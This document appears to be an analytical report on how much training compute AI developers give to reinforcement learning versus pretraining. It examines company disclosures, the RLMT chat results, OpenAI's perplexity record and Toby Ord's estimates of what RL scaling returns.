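Reasoning learned through RL on checkable tasks transfers poorly to everyday requests. Bhaskar, Ye and Chen (2025), in *Language Models that Think, Chat Better*, found that open models trained to reason about maths scored well below their own chat models on chat and creative writing. A developer could therefore devote a large share of its training compute to such RL and gain little in chat quality.

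RL with model-rewarded thinking (RLMT) combines reasoning with RLHF. The model writes out its reasoning before it replies, and a reward model scores the reply. GRPO worked best of the several RL algorithms tested. Each run used about 7,500 real user prompts and had a matching RLHF run without the reasoning. The table shows the GRPO results, averaged over three chat benchmarks (WildBench, AlpacaEval 2 and ArenaHard v2) that use a language model as judge.

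| Starting model | Before RL, no reasoning | After RLHF | After RLMT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, fine-tuned | 7.1 | 32.1 | 35.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, fine-tuned | 12.0 | 31.0 | 34.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, fine-tuned | 18.5 | 35.8 | 44.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, fine-tuned | 17.1 | 31.8 | 39.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, base model | −28.4 | 9.8 | 15.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, base model | −19.8 | 23.5 | 29.0 |

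Most of the improvement came from ordinary RLHF, which added 15 to 25 points to the fine-tuned models. Models that also reasoned finished 3 to 8 points higher, but not all of that difference came from RL. In the first row, the version that had learned to reason during fine-tuning was 4.4 points ahead before RL and 3.3 ahead after it. The lead also narrowed in the second row. Among the fine-tuned models, RL widened the lead only for the two Instruct versions, which their developers had already trained to follow instructions. For the two base models, the reasoning versions had no lead before RL and finished more than 5 points ahead.

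The size of the RLHF gain is further evidence against Christiano's view. RL added a great deal even though the fine-tuning data came from a much stronger model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. But 6,000 prompts is a small set, and the language-model judge may share some of the reward model's mistakes, so people might see a smaller improvement.

The best 8-billion-parameter model also beat much larger ones. It averaged 54.1 over the chat benchmarks and a creative writing test, compared with 32.1 for Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, 45.2 for Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct and 53.2 for GPT-4o. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored higher, at 58.9. The 8-billion-parameter model's result resembles the InstructGPT result, but it isn't a user-preference crossover as defined here, because the larger models had also had preference training.

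As with InstructGPT, the gains in chat did not extend to broader ability. The best model scored 70.0 on MMLU-Redux, a test of general knowledge, the same as the Instruct model it started from. On PopQA, a test of obscure facts, the score fell from 36.4 to 34.0. Reasoning also uses more compute in every rollout and reply, so the comparison with RLHF matched the number of prompts but not the compute.

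### Rubrics and reward models that reason

A better scorer could make more RL worthwhile. One option is a written rubric, which divides a vague judgement into specific questions. For the request for five ideas to regain enthusiasm for a career, a rubric might ask:

- Are there exactly five ideas?
- Could the person act on each one soon?
- Are the ideas different from one another?
- Does the reply avoid assuming that the person can afford to quit?

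A language model answers each question, and the reward is the number of passes. Four questions give five possible totals, so each rollout can provide up to 2.3 bits instead of one. The first question is almost as easy to check as arithmetic, but the others still depend on judgement. A rubric covers only what its writer thought of. A chatbot could learn to satisfy all four questions with dull, generic advice, which further RL would make more common.

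Another option is a reward model that writes out an analysis before it gives a score. That could help it detect a false claim or an instruction that the reply didn't follow. Gao and colleagues found that larger reward models allowed more useful RL, which is some reason for optimism, but they didn't test any that reasoned.

Scoring also takes more compute when the reward model reasons. An 8-billion-parameter chatbot uses about 6.4 × 10¹³ FLOP to write a 1,000-token reply and train on it. An ordinary reward model of the same size adds 25% to that by reading the reply, or 75% in total if it also writes 2,000 tokens of analysis. A developer who switched to such a reasoning reward model would report a higher RL share of compute even if the chatbot trained on the same number of rollouts.

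### The missing scaling curve for chat

None of these studies measures chat quality as RL compute grows by several orders of magnitude. Ouyang and colleagues doubled the length of RL for their smallest model, but reported the effect on standard tests rather than chat quality, and scores on DROP and SQuAD v2 fell slightly below GPT-3's. Gao and colleagues came closest by plotting quality against distance from the starting model, but they measured quality with another reward model. Aouad and colleagues varied the number of comparisons 500-fold without running RL, and Bhaskar and colleagues compared training methods rather than compute budgets.

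A useful experiment would train chatbots from several base models with RL budgets spanning at least a thousandfold range, collect new preference data during training, and have people rate the answers without knowing which model wrote them. It would also fix the length of the models' reasoning or count the compute it uses. Without such an experiment, the evidence for a marginal-return crossover in chat is strong only at the very low RL shares of 2022. It doesn't show whether a developer who already devotes 20% or 50% of training compute to RL should put additional compute into RL or pretraining.

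## Company disclosures: how much compute goes to RL

The equal-spending crossover has probably happened in at least one product. Cursor says that 85% of the compute behind Composer 2.5, a coding model it released in May 2026, was spent on further training after another company finished the base model. Most of that was probably RL. In early 2025, RL accounted for only about 0.2% of FLOP for DeepSeek-R1-Zero and under 0.01% for Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning. These figures are weak evidence about the marginal-return crossover.

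Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the resources behind AI systems, gathered the early estimates in May 2025. The table adds later disclosures and corrects one of Epoch's figures.

| Released | Model | RL compute | Pretraining compute | RL share | Who says so | How firm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jan 2025 | DeepSeek-R1-Zero, first estimate | 6 × 10²³ FLOP | 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 16% | Epoch AI | About 100 times too high |
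| Jan 2025 | DeepSeek-R1-Zero, corrected | 6 × 10²¹ FLOP | 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 0.2% | Calculated from the number of rollouts | Fairly firm |
| Jan 2025 | DeepSeek-R1, all stages | 142,000 chip-hours | 2.78 million chip-hours | 5% | DeepSeek | Firm, but includes some fine-tuning |
| Apr 2025 | Llama-Nemotron Ultra | About 10²³ FLOP | 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP | Under 1% | Epoch AI, from Nvidia's chip-hours | Probably too high |
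| Apr 2025 | Phi-4-reasoning | 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP | Over 4 × 10²³ FLOP | Under 0.01% | Epoch AI | Rough, but clearly tiny |
| Apr 2025 | o3 | Ten times o1's | Unknown | Unknown | OpenAI's graph | A ratio only |
| Jul 2025 | Grok 4 | About equal to pretraining | No figure | About half | xAI's chart | No numbers on the axis |
| Feb 2026 | Composer 1.5 | More than pretraining, counting all post-training | Unnamed base model | Possibly over half | Cursor | Hard to check |
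| Mar 2026 | Composer 2 | At most 1.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP | At least 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP | At most 75% | A Cursor employee | Share approximate, FLOP derived |
| May 2026 | Composer 2.5 | At most 3.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP | At least 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP | At most 85% | Cursor | Share from Cursor, FLOP derived |

### Reasoning models in early 2025

Phi-4-reasoning, which has 14 billion parameters, is the easiest to work through. Its RL stage had 90 steps, and at each step the model wrote eight rollouts for each of 64 problems. Epoch AI read an average length of about 10,000 tokens off a graph, which gives

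90 × 64 × 8 × 10,000 ≈ 460 million tokens

Learning from these tokens took 3.9 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, at 6 FLOP per parameter per token. Generating them took another 2 FLOP per parameter per token, which brings the total to 5.2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. Epoch's own estimate is lower, and its comparison implies that pretraining took more than 10,000 times that estimate.

DeepSeek-R1 matters more for forecasts, because Epoch treated it as a possible guide to OpenAI's o1, which had similar benchmark scores. Ege Erdil made the estimate in Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek-R1*, for the RL stage that produced R1-Zero. He inferred 8,000 training steps and an average rollout of 4,000 tokens from DeepSeek's graphs. He could not find the number of rollouts per step, so he borrowed it from the company's earlier work, which used 1,024 problems with 64 rollouts each. The model is a mixture of experts, meaning that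 it uses only some of its parameters for each token, in this case 37 billion out of 671 billion. Erdil counted 8 FLOP per active parameter per token for generation and learning together. His result was

8,000 × 1,024 × 64 × 4,000 × 37 billion × 8 ≈ 6 × 10²³ FLOP

or a little under 20% of the compute that DeepSeek used to pretrain the base model.

Erdil called the batch size his biggest uncertainty and thought he might be off by a factor of two. He had assumed 65,536 rollouts per step, which is 128 times the 512 that R1-Zero used. R1-Zero generated about 5.3 million rollouts over the whole run. With Erdil's other figures unchanged, RL took about 6.3 × 10²¹ FLOP, or 0.2% of pretraining compute. If the rollouts averaged 10,000 tokens instead of 4,000, RL's share would be 0.5%.

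The hardware time also rules out the first estimate. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), R1-Zero trained on 512 Nvidia H800 chips for about 198 hours. Performing 6 × 10²³ FLOP in that time would have required each chip to exceed its theoretical peak speed, even in 8-bit arithmetic.

R1-Zero's run took about 101,000 chip-hours, and the later stages that produced R1 took another 41,000. Figures in the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) put pretraining at 2.78 million chip-hours, including extending the model to longer documents. R1-Zero's RL share is therefore about 3.5% in chip-hours but 0.2% in FLOP, because each chip did about a twentieth as much arithmetic per hour as in pretraining. Epoch's May 2025 projection of convergence started from R1, and a forecast with that starting point should begin a factor of 100 further from the crossover than Epoch's did.

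The same problem affects Epoch's estimate for Nvidia's Llama-Nemotron Ultra. Nvidia reported 140,000 chip-hours of RL, and Epoch converted them to FLOP by assuming the chips ran at 30% of their peak speed. If the chips ran as slowly as DeepSeek's, the RL share was around 0.02%.

OpenAI disclosed o3's training compute only relative to o1's. A graph in its announcement video plots AIME scores against training compute, with o3 at ten times the compute of o1. Epoch argues that the axis must show only RL compute, because the earliest version of o1 on the graph already scored about 25% with a ten-thousandth of o3's compute, which would be unlikely if that figure included pretraining. The graph therefore shows how fast OpenAI was scaling RL, but not how close RL compute was to pretraining compute. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wrote in January 2025 that spending on RL was "small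 for all players" and that companies were trying to raise it to hundreds of millions of dollars and beyond. Epoch points out that he was presumably guessing about other companies.

### xAI's unnumbered chart

xAI came closer to announcing a crossover in July 2025. At the launch of Grok 4, it presented a chart in which the bar for RL compute was about as tall as the bar for pretraining, on an axis with no numbers.

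Such a chart can still show that two amounts are equal, since bars of the same height on one axis stand for the same amount whatever the scale. Unequal bars would be harder to interpret, because on a logarithmic axis a slightly taller bar could mean ten times as much compute. In either case, the chart can't be combined with another company's figures because it lacks absolute amounts.

The bigger difficulty is that it is unclear what the bars measure. Suppose they measure chip-hours, and each chip does a fifth as much arithmetic per hour in RL as in pretraining. Equal bars would then mean that RL used 17% of the combined FLOP. The chart is reasonable evidence that xAI had greatly increased its spending on RL, but much weaker evidence that RL and pretraining used the same number of FLOP.

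### Cursor's Composer models

Cursor's *Introducing Composer 1.5* (February 2026) contains the first explicit claim in the table that post-training used more compute than pretraining the base model. Cursor had scaled RL by a factor of 20 on the same pretrained model it used for Composer 1.

Post-training can include fine-tuning as well as RL, but RL had been scaled up so far that it probably made up most of the total. If RL made up nearly all of the post-training compute, Composer 1's RL had already used more than 5% as much compute as its pretraining. The identity of the base model is a larger unknown, and it matters because the crossover is easier to reach with a base that took less compute to pretrain. An RL run that used as much compute as DeepSeek-V3's pretraining would reach the crossover for that model, but would use only 8% as much compute as the pretraining behind Llama-Nemotron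 Ultra. When Composer 1 came out, a user asked the Cursor researcher Sasha Rush whether the company had started from an open model, and he replied that its main focus was RL. The programmer Simon Willison described Rush's answers on the subject as evasive.

Cursor's Composer 2, released in March 2026, is built on Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Lee Robinson of Cursor said that about a quarter of the compute came from the base model. The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026) applies his figure only to pretraining, but Digital Applied (2026) describes it as a split of compute, which fits better with what Cursor published later.

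Cursor states on its product page that 85% of the compute for Composer 2.5 "goes into additional training and RL", so the figure covers more than RL. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes continued pretraining, in which the model is trained further to predict the next token of new text. For Composer 2, this text was mostly code, and a short round of supervised fine-tuning came between continued pretraining and RL.

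The 85% figure still fairly strongly suggests that RL used at least half of the total compute. The base model accounts for 15%, so RL's share falls below half only if continued pretraining used more than 35%, or over 2.3 times the compute that Moonshot used for the entire base model. That is possible, because *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, lists the additional training data as undisclosed, but it would require an extraordinary amount of text.

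Moonshot trained Kimi K2 on 15.5 trillion tokens with 32 billion active parameters, which took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Kimi K2.5 added further training. BestHub's *Cursor Returns with Composer 2.5* reads Cursor's chart as giving each of these two stages 7.5% of Composer 2.5's total compute. If that is right, Composer 2.5 took about 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP in all, and Cursor would have needed over 70 trillion tokens of continued pretraining to keep RL below half. Composer 2 is less clear, because RL would fall below half if continued pretraining took more than a quarter of the total, which is as much compute as Moonshot had used for the base.

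So Composer 2.5 has probably passed the equal-spending crossover, at least if the 85% refers to FLOP. But it is a coding model, and two companies paid for its training. Moonshot had already released the base model, so Cursor never had to choose between pretraining it and doing more RL. A company that gets its base model this way will naturally use most of its own compute on later stages, even if pretraining still offers better returns to a company that must pay for both.

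Cursor may soon face that choice itself. It says it is training a much larger model from scratch with SpaceXAI, using ten times as much total compute. The compute split for that model would be better evidence of what one developer prefers when pretraining and RL share a budget.

### Chip-hours, failed experiments and borrowed text

These figures are hard to compare partly because RL uses hardware differently from pretraining. For Composer 2, Cursor updated the model's weights on a training cluster while a partner, Fireworks AI, ran the model on separate clusters in the United States and Europe to generate rollouts. A count that covered only the training cluster would miss all of the generation. Much of the arithmetic for generation used 4-bit numbers, while the backward pass in training used 8-bit numbers, so one FLOP did not always require the same amount of hardware. The agent also needed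 virtual machines to run code. Cursor's system manages hundreds of thousands of them per cluster, and a FLOP count for AI chips leaves out the work they do on ordinary processors.

*Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) assumes that pretraining runs chips at 15% to 35% of their peak speed. For RL, it gives 5% to 20% in the main text but 1% to 10% in the appendix. R1-Zero's figures imply less than 2%, which favours the appendix's range. If RL uses chips a fifth as efficiently as pretraining, it needs 83% of the chip-hours to account for half of the FLOP.

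This could change the conclusion about Composer 2.5. Suppose its 85% refers to chip-hours and consists of 75 points of RL and 10 of continued pretraining. If RL gets a fifth as many FLOP per chip-hour as pretraining, it would account for 38% of the FLOP. Cursor more likely measured compute in FLOP, because anyone can calculate Moonshot's FLOP from its published parameter and token counts, but this is an inference.

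Final training runs are also a small part of what developers spend. Denain and Wu estimate that they made up 9.6% of about $5 billion in research and development compute spending at OpenAI in 2024, 22.6% of $141 million at the Chinese company MiniMax, and 12.3% of $216 million at its competitor Z.ai. The rest went to experiments, synthetic data and models never released. The estimates have wide margins of error, and a single video model accounts for around 40% of MiniMax's training cost.

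Because of failed runs, RL's share of a final model's compute could be a very misleading guide to its share of all research compute. Suppose a developer's final run uses 90 units of compute on pretraining and 10 on RL, and that this run is a tenth of its research compute. RL's share of the total could then be anywhere between 1% and 91%, depending on how much of the other 900 units went to RL. Epoch AI raised the same concern in 2025, noting that a company might need many parallel experiments to find problems and reward models that worked.

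RL compute is even harder to account for when a model trains on text written by RL-trained models. Phi-4-reasoning needed very little RL partly because it first imitated reasoning written by OpenAI's o3-mini, and Llama-Nemotron Ultra learned from text that DeepSeek-R1 had generated. In both cases another company had already done the RL. DeepSeek trained R1 from the V3 base model, then used R1-series models to teach the finished chat version of V3 to reason. The 5,000 chip-hours that DeepSeek lists for V3's post-training therefore leave out the RL used to train those R1-series models.

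The same problem will affect the pretraining side of the ratio as RL-trained models write more of the text used for pretraining. A developer might train a model with RL, have it write a trillion tokens of worked solutions, and pretrain the next model on them. The second model's RL share of compute could be low even though much of what it learned came from the first model's RL training.

Current methods also make it less clear what counts as RL. During Composer 2.5's training, if the model tried to use a tool that did not exist, Cursor could insert a reminder of the available tools at that point in the rollout. The model's predictions with the reminder then served as a target for its predictions without it. This happens inside an RL run, but the model gets a correction for each token, as it would in distillation. Cursor also had agents create tasks by deleting features from working software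 for the model to practise restoring. Anyone strictly counting RL compute would have to decide whether to include the compute used to prepare those tasks.

Scale AI supplies training data and practice environments to AI developers. Kantrowitz (2026), in *Most AI Training Is Moving To Reinforcement Learning, Scale AI Says*, quotes its head of product for agents, Chetan Rane, as saying that over half of Scale's training work involved RL, up from probably less than a quarter six months earlier. Customers' orders changed rapidly, but these figures have no direct bearing on RL's share of compute, because they cover only one supplier and developers can pretrain on existing text without ordering anything from Scale.

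### OpenAI's record of pretraining progress

In November 2026, OpenAI published a record of how well its base models predict text, which companies usually keep secret. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, gave several of the values in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*. The measure is log-perplexity, the average pretraining loss per token on text held out from training, in this case internal OpenAI code. The last column below converts it to the probability that a model typically gives the correct next token, assuming natural logarithms.

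| Base model | Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% |
| The model that began solving open maths problems | 0.76 | 47% |
| Range where OpenAI expects further major capabilities | 0.68–0.70 | About 50% |

Zvi Mowshowitz analysed the full graph, which includes the models in between, on his Substack. He sees little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, and then a very large improvement by GPT-6.2. He concludes that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and the move to reasoning models, except for GPT-4.5, which was simply larger. Pachocki also points to a steep acceleration in 2026 and attributes most of it to long-term research and investment in compute.

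If Mowshowitz is right, most of the progress for over two years came from RL and longer reasoning. Pretraining progress may have been flat because OpenAI was not putting much more compute into it, so this is not clear evidence that pretraining had stopped producing gains or that the marginal-return crossover had arrived. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports Epoch AI's view that GPT-5 used less pretraining compute than GPT-4.5, at a time when a run of the next size up would have occupied around half of OpenAI's chips for three months. Once OpenAI had invested more in pretraining, the loss fell again.

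The shape of the graph may also be partly an artefact. Mowshowitz reports that Toby Ord suspects this. Mowshowitz himself doubts it, though he notes that there is little held-out data. OpenAI changed its tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. If the new tokenizer used 10% fewer tokens for the same code, each token would carry more information, and a model that predicted the code exactly as well as GPT-4 would score 1.01 instead of 0.91. If the graph doesn't correct for this, it understates the improvement in the flat period. The change cannot explain the fall in 2026 unless OpenAI changed tokenizers again.

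The recent fall may also be exaggerated. If AI models wrote some of the held-out code, newer base models might predict it better simply because they trained on more AI-written code. OpenAI has not said how much of the test set this could affect. Tests on text known to be written by people, scored per character instead of per token, would help settle the question.

Mustafa Suleyman, who leads Microsoft's AI division, has provided one outside comparison. He reported that the company's MAI-2 base model scored 0.819 on OpenAI's own test set with the same tokenizer, and he placed it close to the base model of GPT-5.6 Sol. The comparison suggests that the measure works across at least two companies, but it does not test whether the graph has the right shape over time.

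The scores don't show how much compute OpenAI used for either stage, so they can't be used to date the equal-spending crossover. They also leave out most of what RL achieves because, as Pachocki notes, reasoning greatly increases a model's capabilities without lowering its perplexity. They do show that OpenAI still found large improvements in pretraining after scaling RL heavily. Some of those improvements may have come from RL, since Pachocki says that AI systems contributed meaningfully to the design of OpenAI's most recent models.

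## Benchmark analyses: how much improvement RL compute buys

Companies disclose little about what they spend on RL and even less about how much it improves their models, but they do publish benchmark scores. In *How Well Does RL Scale?* (October 2025), Toby Ord used those scores to estimate RL's returns. He concluded that a developer needs 10,000 times more RL compute to match the gain from 100 times more inference compute, and perhaps a million times more to match the gain from 100 times more pretraining compute. These estimates bear on the marginal-return crossover, but they come from a handful of charts, and the comparison with pretraining is the weaker of the two. Even at face value, they suggest that RL should get about a quarter of the training budget, which is more than most developers gave it in early 2025.

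### Two slopes on OpenAI's charts

When OpenAI announced o1 in September 2024, it published one graph of the model's AIME accuracy against RL compute and another against inference compute. Each covers roughly a hundredfold range on a logarithmic axis, and the points lie close to a straight line. Ord read these values from them:

| What grew 100-fold | Accuracy at the start | Accuracy at the end | Gain per factor of ten |
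|---|---|---|---|
| RL compute | 33% | 66% | 16.5 points |
| Inference compute | 20% | 80% | 30 points |

The RL line is about half as steep as the inference line, so RL needs about twice as many factors of ten in compute for the same gain. If 100 times more inference compute takes a model from 20% to 80%, RL would need 100 × 100, or 10,000, times more RL compute. That figure is rounded. At 16.5 points per factor of ten, the 60-point gain takes 3.6 factors of ten, or about 4,300 times more compute.

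OpenAI's graph from the launch of o3 comes closer to the rule. It covers o1 and then o3, with accuracy on another version of the AIME rising from 26% to 88% as RL compute grows 10,000-fold. At that rate, going from 20% to 80% would take about 7,400 times more RL compute.

More evidence supports the inference slope than the RL slope, which comes from one company and one maths competition. Ord found about the same inference slope for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet on an AIME test and for several OpenAI models on ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles, though he notes that some models level off before they reach 80%. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) objects that a few points on unnumbered axes can't support strong conclusions, especially when details that outsiders can't see often change scaling trends. The November 2025 version of Ord's paper partly addresses this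 with a copy of the o1 graph that labels the relative amounts of compute, which confirms the hundredfold range but adds no new data.

Epoch AI's stronger objection is that better methods can make the RL line steeper. The improved recipe in the study by Khatri and colleagues, which fitted sigmoid curves to RL runs, had more than twice the slope of GRPO on comparable benchmarks. If OpenAI has doubled its slope since o1, a 100-fold increase in RL compute would now produce the improvement that Ord thought would take a 10,000-fold increase. Epoch AI concedes that the study used far less compute than o1 or o3. But it points out that OpenAI had little reason to make RL efficient while RL was a small part of the cost of training, and that developers have since built better and more varied tasks.

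#### Why the RL line might be shallow

Ord thought the shallow slope fitted his argument that RL provides little information. A commenter in an online discussion of the essay pointed out a gap in this explanation. If RL always needed 10,000 times more compute than pretraining for the same gain, its line on a logarithmic axis would move to the right but keep the same slope. The line would be shallower only if RL became less efficient as training went on.

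Ord accepted the point and suggested that longer rollouts could be part of the answer. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's rollouts grew steadily during training, from about 500 tokens to about 9,000. When rollout length grows in proportion to the number of steps, total compute grows with the square of that number, so 100 times more compute allows only ten times more steps. If the score rises with the logarithm of the number of steps, its slope against compute is half what it would be with constant-length rollouts. A developer could avoid some of this slowdown by controlling rollout length.

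Longer rollouts may also explain part of the improvement in the o1 RL graph. If o1's answers tripled in length over the training that OpenAI plotted, the inference slope implies that longer answers alone would account for about 14 of the 33 points. The graph doesn't show answer length, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from longer answers.

### Better answers or longer answers

Ord used a different comparison to separate the gain at a fixed answer length from the gain due to writing more. He plotted Claude 3.7 Sonnet's scores against the number of tokens it wrote at several reasoning budgets and drew a line through the points. He then added the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which he assumed was the model Anthropic had started from, to the same graph. The vertical gap between the older model and the line is the gain at a fixed answer length. The rest of the improvement,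 along the line, comes from writing more.

| Benchmark | Gain at fixed length | Gain from longer answers | Share from longer answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, hardest level | 6 points | 28 points | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 9 points | 15 points | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME | 4 points | 45 points | 92% |

On the MATH problems, the longest answers had about 30 times as many tokens as the older model's. Two Epoch AI researchers, Anson Ho and Arden Berg, had used the same data to suggest that RL and longer reasoning each contributed about half the gain. They measured RL's part by switching off 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mode, but even then the model wrote about twice as much as its predecessor, a difference that Ord's method corrects for.

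Comparing o3 with o1 tests the exchange rate directly. OpenAI trained o3 with ten times as much RL compute as o1, and o3 needed about a third as many tokens to reach the same score. The tenfold increase in RL compute therefore had about the same effect as a threefold increase in inference, as the slopes predict. Ord found another threefold reduction in tokens between o3 and GPT-5 on GPQA Diamond and on SWE-bench, a test of fixing software. He writes that this would fit if GPT-5 had used ten times as much RL compute as o3, but OpenAI hasn't disclosed that ratio, so the GPT-5 comparison can't confirm the exchange rate.

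#### What changed besides RL

Critics object that released models differ in more than their RL, since a newer model may also have a better base, better fine-tuning data or different test settings. These differences are a good reason to distrust the exact percentages, but a better base would strengthen Ord's case. If Anthropic had improved 3.7 Sonnet's pretraining, some of the 6 points on MATH would come from pretraining, and RL's gain at a fixed length would be even smaller. The same applies to o3's threefold saving. Differences in test settings could move the result either way.

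#### Who gets credit for long reasoning

RL teaches models to reason at length, so some critics would credit it with all 34 points on MATH. One asked whether xAI could match the finished Grok 4 by letting the pre-RL version reason for 100 times longer. If Grok 4 had about 10,000 times more RL than that earlier version, Ord's rule implies that it could. That seems very unlikely, because a model that hasn't learned to use a long chain of reasoning soon stops benefiting from extra length. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, sees some reason to believe that new models reach scores that earlier ones could hardly have reached at any level of spending. Where that is true, no amount of extra inference compute is equivalent to the extra training.

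Ord agrees that RL makes the longer reasoning possible, but points out that the developer then has to pay for it every time someone uses the model. Either way of counting can be right, depending on the question. RL added 6 points at a fixed answer length, and may have added as many as 34 for a developer willing to pay for answers 30 times as long.

A developer can't decide from either figure alone whether to put the next unit of compute into RL or pretraining. The 6 points leave out a benefit that users get. But crediting all 34 points to RL would be unfair unless pretraining is also credited for improving the use of long reasoning, and some evidence suggests that pretraining does help. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026) compared two OpenAI models released together, the larger of which was trained with nine times as much compute. On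 SciCode, a set of scientific programming problems, the larger model gained about five times as much from each extra token. On another benchmark, tau2-bench, the smaller model gained more.

### Converting RL into pretraining

Each step from GPT-1 to GPT-4 used about 100 times more pretraining compute than the last. To estimate how much RL would give a similar improvement, Ord combined two exchange rates:

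1. A hundredfold increase in training compute is worth about a thousandfold increase in inference compute, or three factors of ten.
2. RL needs twice as many factors of ten as inference, so it needs six, or a millionfold increase.

Ord calls this an educated guess. He illustrates the scale with Grok 4, which xAI trained on 200,000 chips. A millionfold increase would mean replacing each chip with five data centres of 200,000 chips each, and running them would take as much electricity as the world uses in five years.

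The least reliable step is the conversion rate between training and inference compute. Ord took it from a 2021 study of board games by Andy Jones and from Villalobos and Atkinson, who examined techniques such as resampling and chain of thought in 2023, before the first reasoning models. They estimated that saving one order of magnitude of training compute requires one to two orders of magnitude more inference compute. Ord used the midpoint. The low end would reduce the million to 10,000, and the high end would raise it to 100 million.

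Ruiloba Portilla tested the rate on more recent models. To score 70% on GPQA Diamond, models trained with around 10²⁴ FLOP needed 1.6 million inference tokens, while models trained with around 10²⁵ FLOP needed 111,300. He reports this difference as 1.4 orders of magnitude, but it is a factor of 14, or only about 1.2 orders of magnitude. At that rate, a hundredfold increase in pretraining would be equivalent to about 40,000 times more RL compute. If the models with less training were also smaller, they used less compute per token, and the figure would be even lower.

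He also found that, in every release period he examined, scores levelled off beyond some number of tokens. A thousandfold increase in inference may therefore be unable to replace a hundredfold increase in training, whatever the exchange rate between the two is for smaller increases.

### The end of cheap RL scaling

RL was a good deal in 2024 and 2025 because developers started from such a small amount. In Ord's illustration, RL grew from 1% of pretraining compute for o1 to 10% for o3. That tenfold increase raised total training compute by only 9%. Later increases cost far more:

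| RL compute relative to pretraining | After a tenfold increase | Growth in total training compute |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 1.09 times |
| 10% | 100% | 1.8 times |
| 100% | 1,000% | 5.5 times |
| 1,000% | 10,000% | 9.2 times |

Each row adds about the same improvement, as long as the line stays straight. Ord took xAI's chart for Grok 4 as a sign that one company had already reached the third row, and he thought OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were probably not far behind. In his October essay, he expected a further tenfold increase in RL to bring one more jump in reasoning beyond GPT-5, followed by "the end of the line for cheap RL-scaling". In November he softened this to "another jump or two", from a tenfold or hundredfold increase.

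Ord's arithmetic is sound, but the initial ratio of RL compute to pretraining compute is uncertain. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's RL used about 0.2% as many FLOP as its pretraining, so DeepSeek could have scaled up RL 500-fold before doubling total training compute. The bars in xAI's chart may measure chip-hours, in which case Grok 4 also had more room to scale RL than Ord assumed.

Ord concluded that further progress from scaling compute would have to come mainly from inference, which developers pay for with every answer. Epoch AI doubts that inference will stay so expensive, because the cost of reaching a given capability has been falling by very roughly five to ten times a year. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems, o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to score 27% in April 2025. By December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million, but its tokens were more expensive, so the cost fell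 about threefold. If costs fell tenfold a year, a task that costs $50,000 when a model first manages it would cost $500 two years later.

Falling prices weaken Ord's economic conclusion more than his estimate of RL's returns. Some of the savings come from cheaper chips and from distillation, which would also benefit a model improved through pretraining. Epoch AI adds that small distilled models tend to do better on benchmarks than in general use, so the real savings may be smaller.

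Inference spending can also rise because models are doing larger tasks. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* separates this from using more compute on the same task. If a model uses ten times as many tokens on a task that would take a person ten hours as on a one-hour task, its cost per hour of human work is the same, and a customer may be willing to pay the larger bill.

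### Models released since the prediction

Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines results from many benchmarks into one scale, and it allows a rough check on Ord's expectation. Each of these models had the highest score when it was released:

| Model | Release | Index |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.7 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 147.1 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150.0 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | December 2025 | 155.1 |
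| GPT-5.5 Pro | April 2026 | 161.7 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 |

The best score rose by 7.3 points in the eight months before GPT-5 and by 12.5 in the ten months after it. Epoch AI puts the trend since the first reasoning models at 14 points a year. Benchmark progress up to mid-2026 did not slow sharply after one more jump, contrary to one reading of Ord's essay.

His claim about RL compute is harder to test. The step from o1 to o3 added 4.4 points with ten times as much RL compute. If every further 4.4 points required another tenfold increase, the rise from GPT-5 to Claude Fable 5 would have taken about 700 times as much RL compute. Even if GPT-5 used only a tenth as much compute for RL as for pretraining, total training compute would have had to grow more than 60-fold in ten months. The Decoder's *Compute scaling drives reasoning model gains but cannot last forever* (2025) puts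 the industry's usual growth at about fourfold a year. The index has wide margins of error, so the required increase in RL compute could be much smaller than 700-fold, but something besides RL compute almost certainly helped.

Better pretraining is one possible explanation. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, OpenAI's perplexity record shows its base models improving again from GPT-5.3 onwards. The period just before that is more informative about later training, because OpenAI's index score rose by 3.3 points in the four months between GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 while its pretraining measure was roughly flat. Ord suspects that the flat stretch is a measurement artefact. If it isn't, most of the gain came from later training or heavier use of inference. The gain is about as large as the step from o3 to GPT-5, so it could be the extra jump that Ord allowed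 for. But OpenAI hasn't said how much RL compute it used, and better tasks or algorithms could have produced the same gain.

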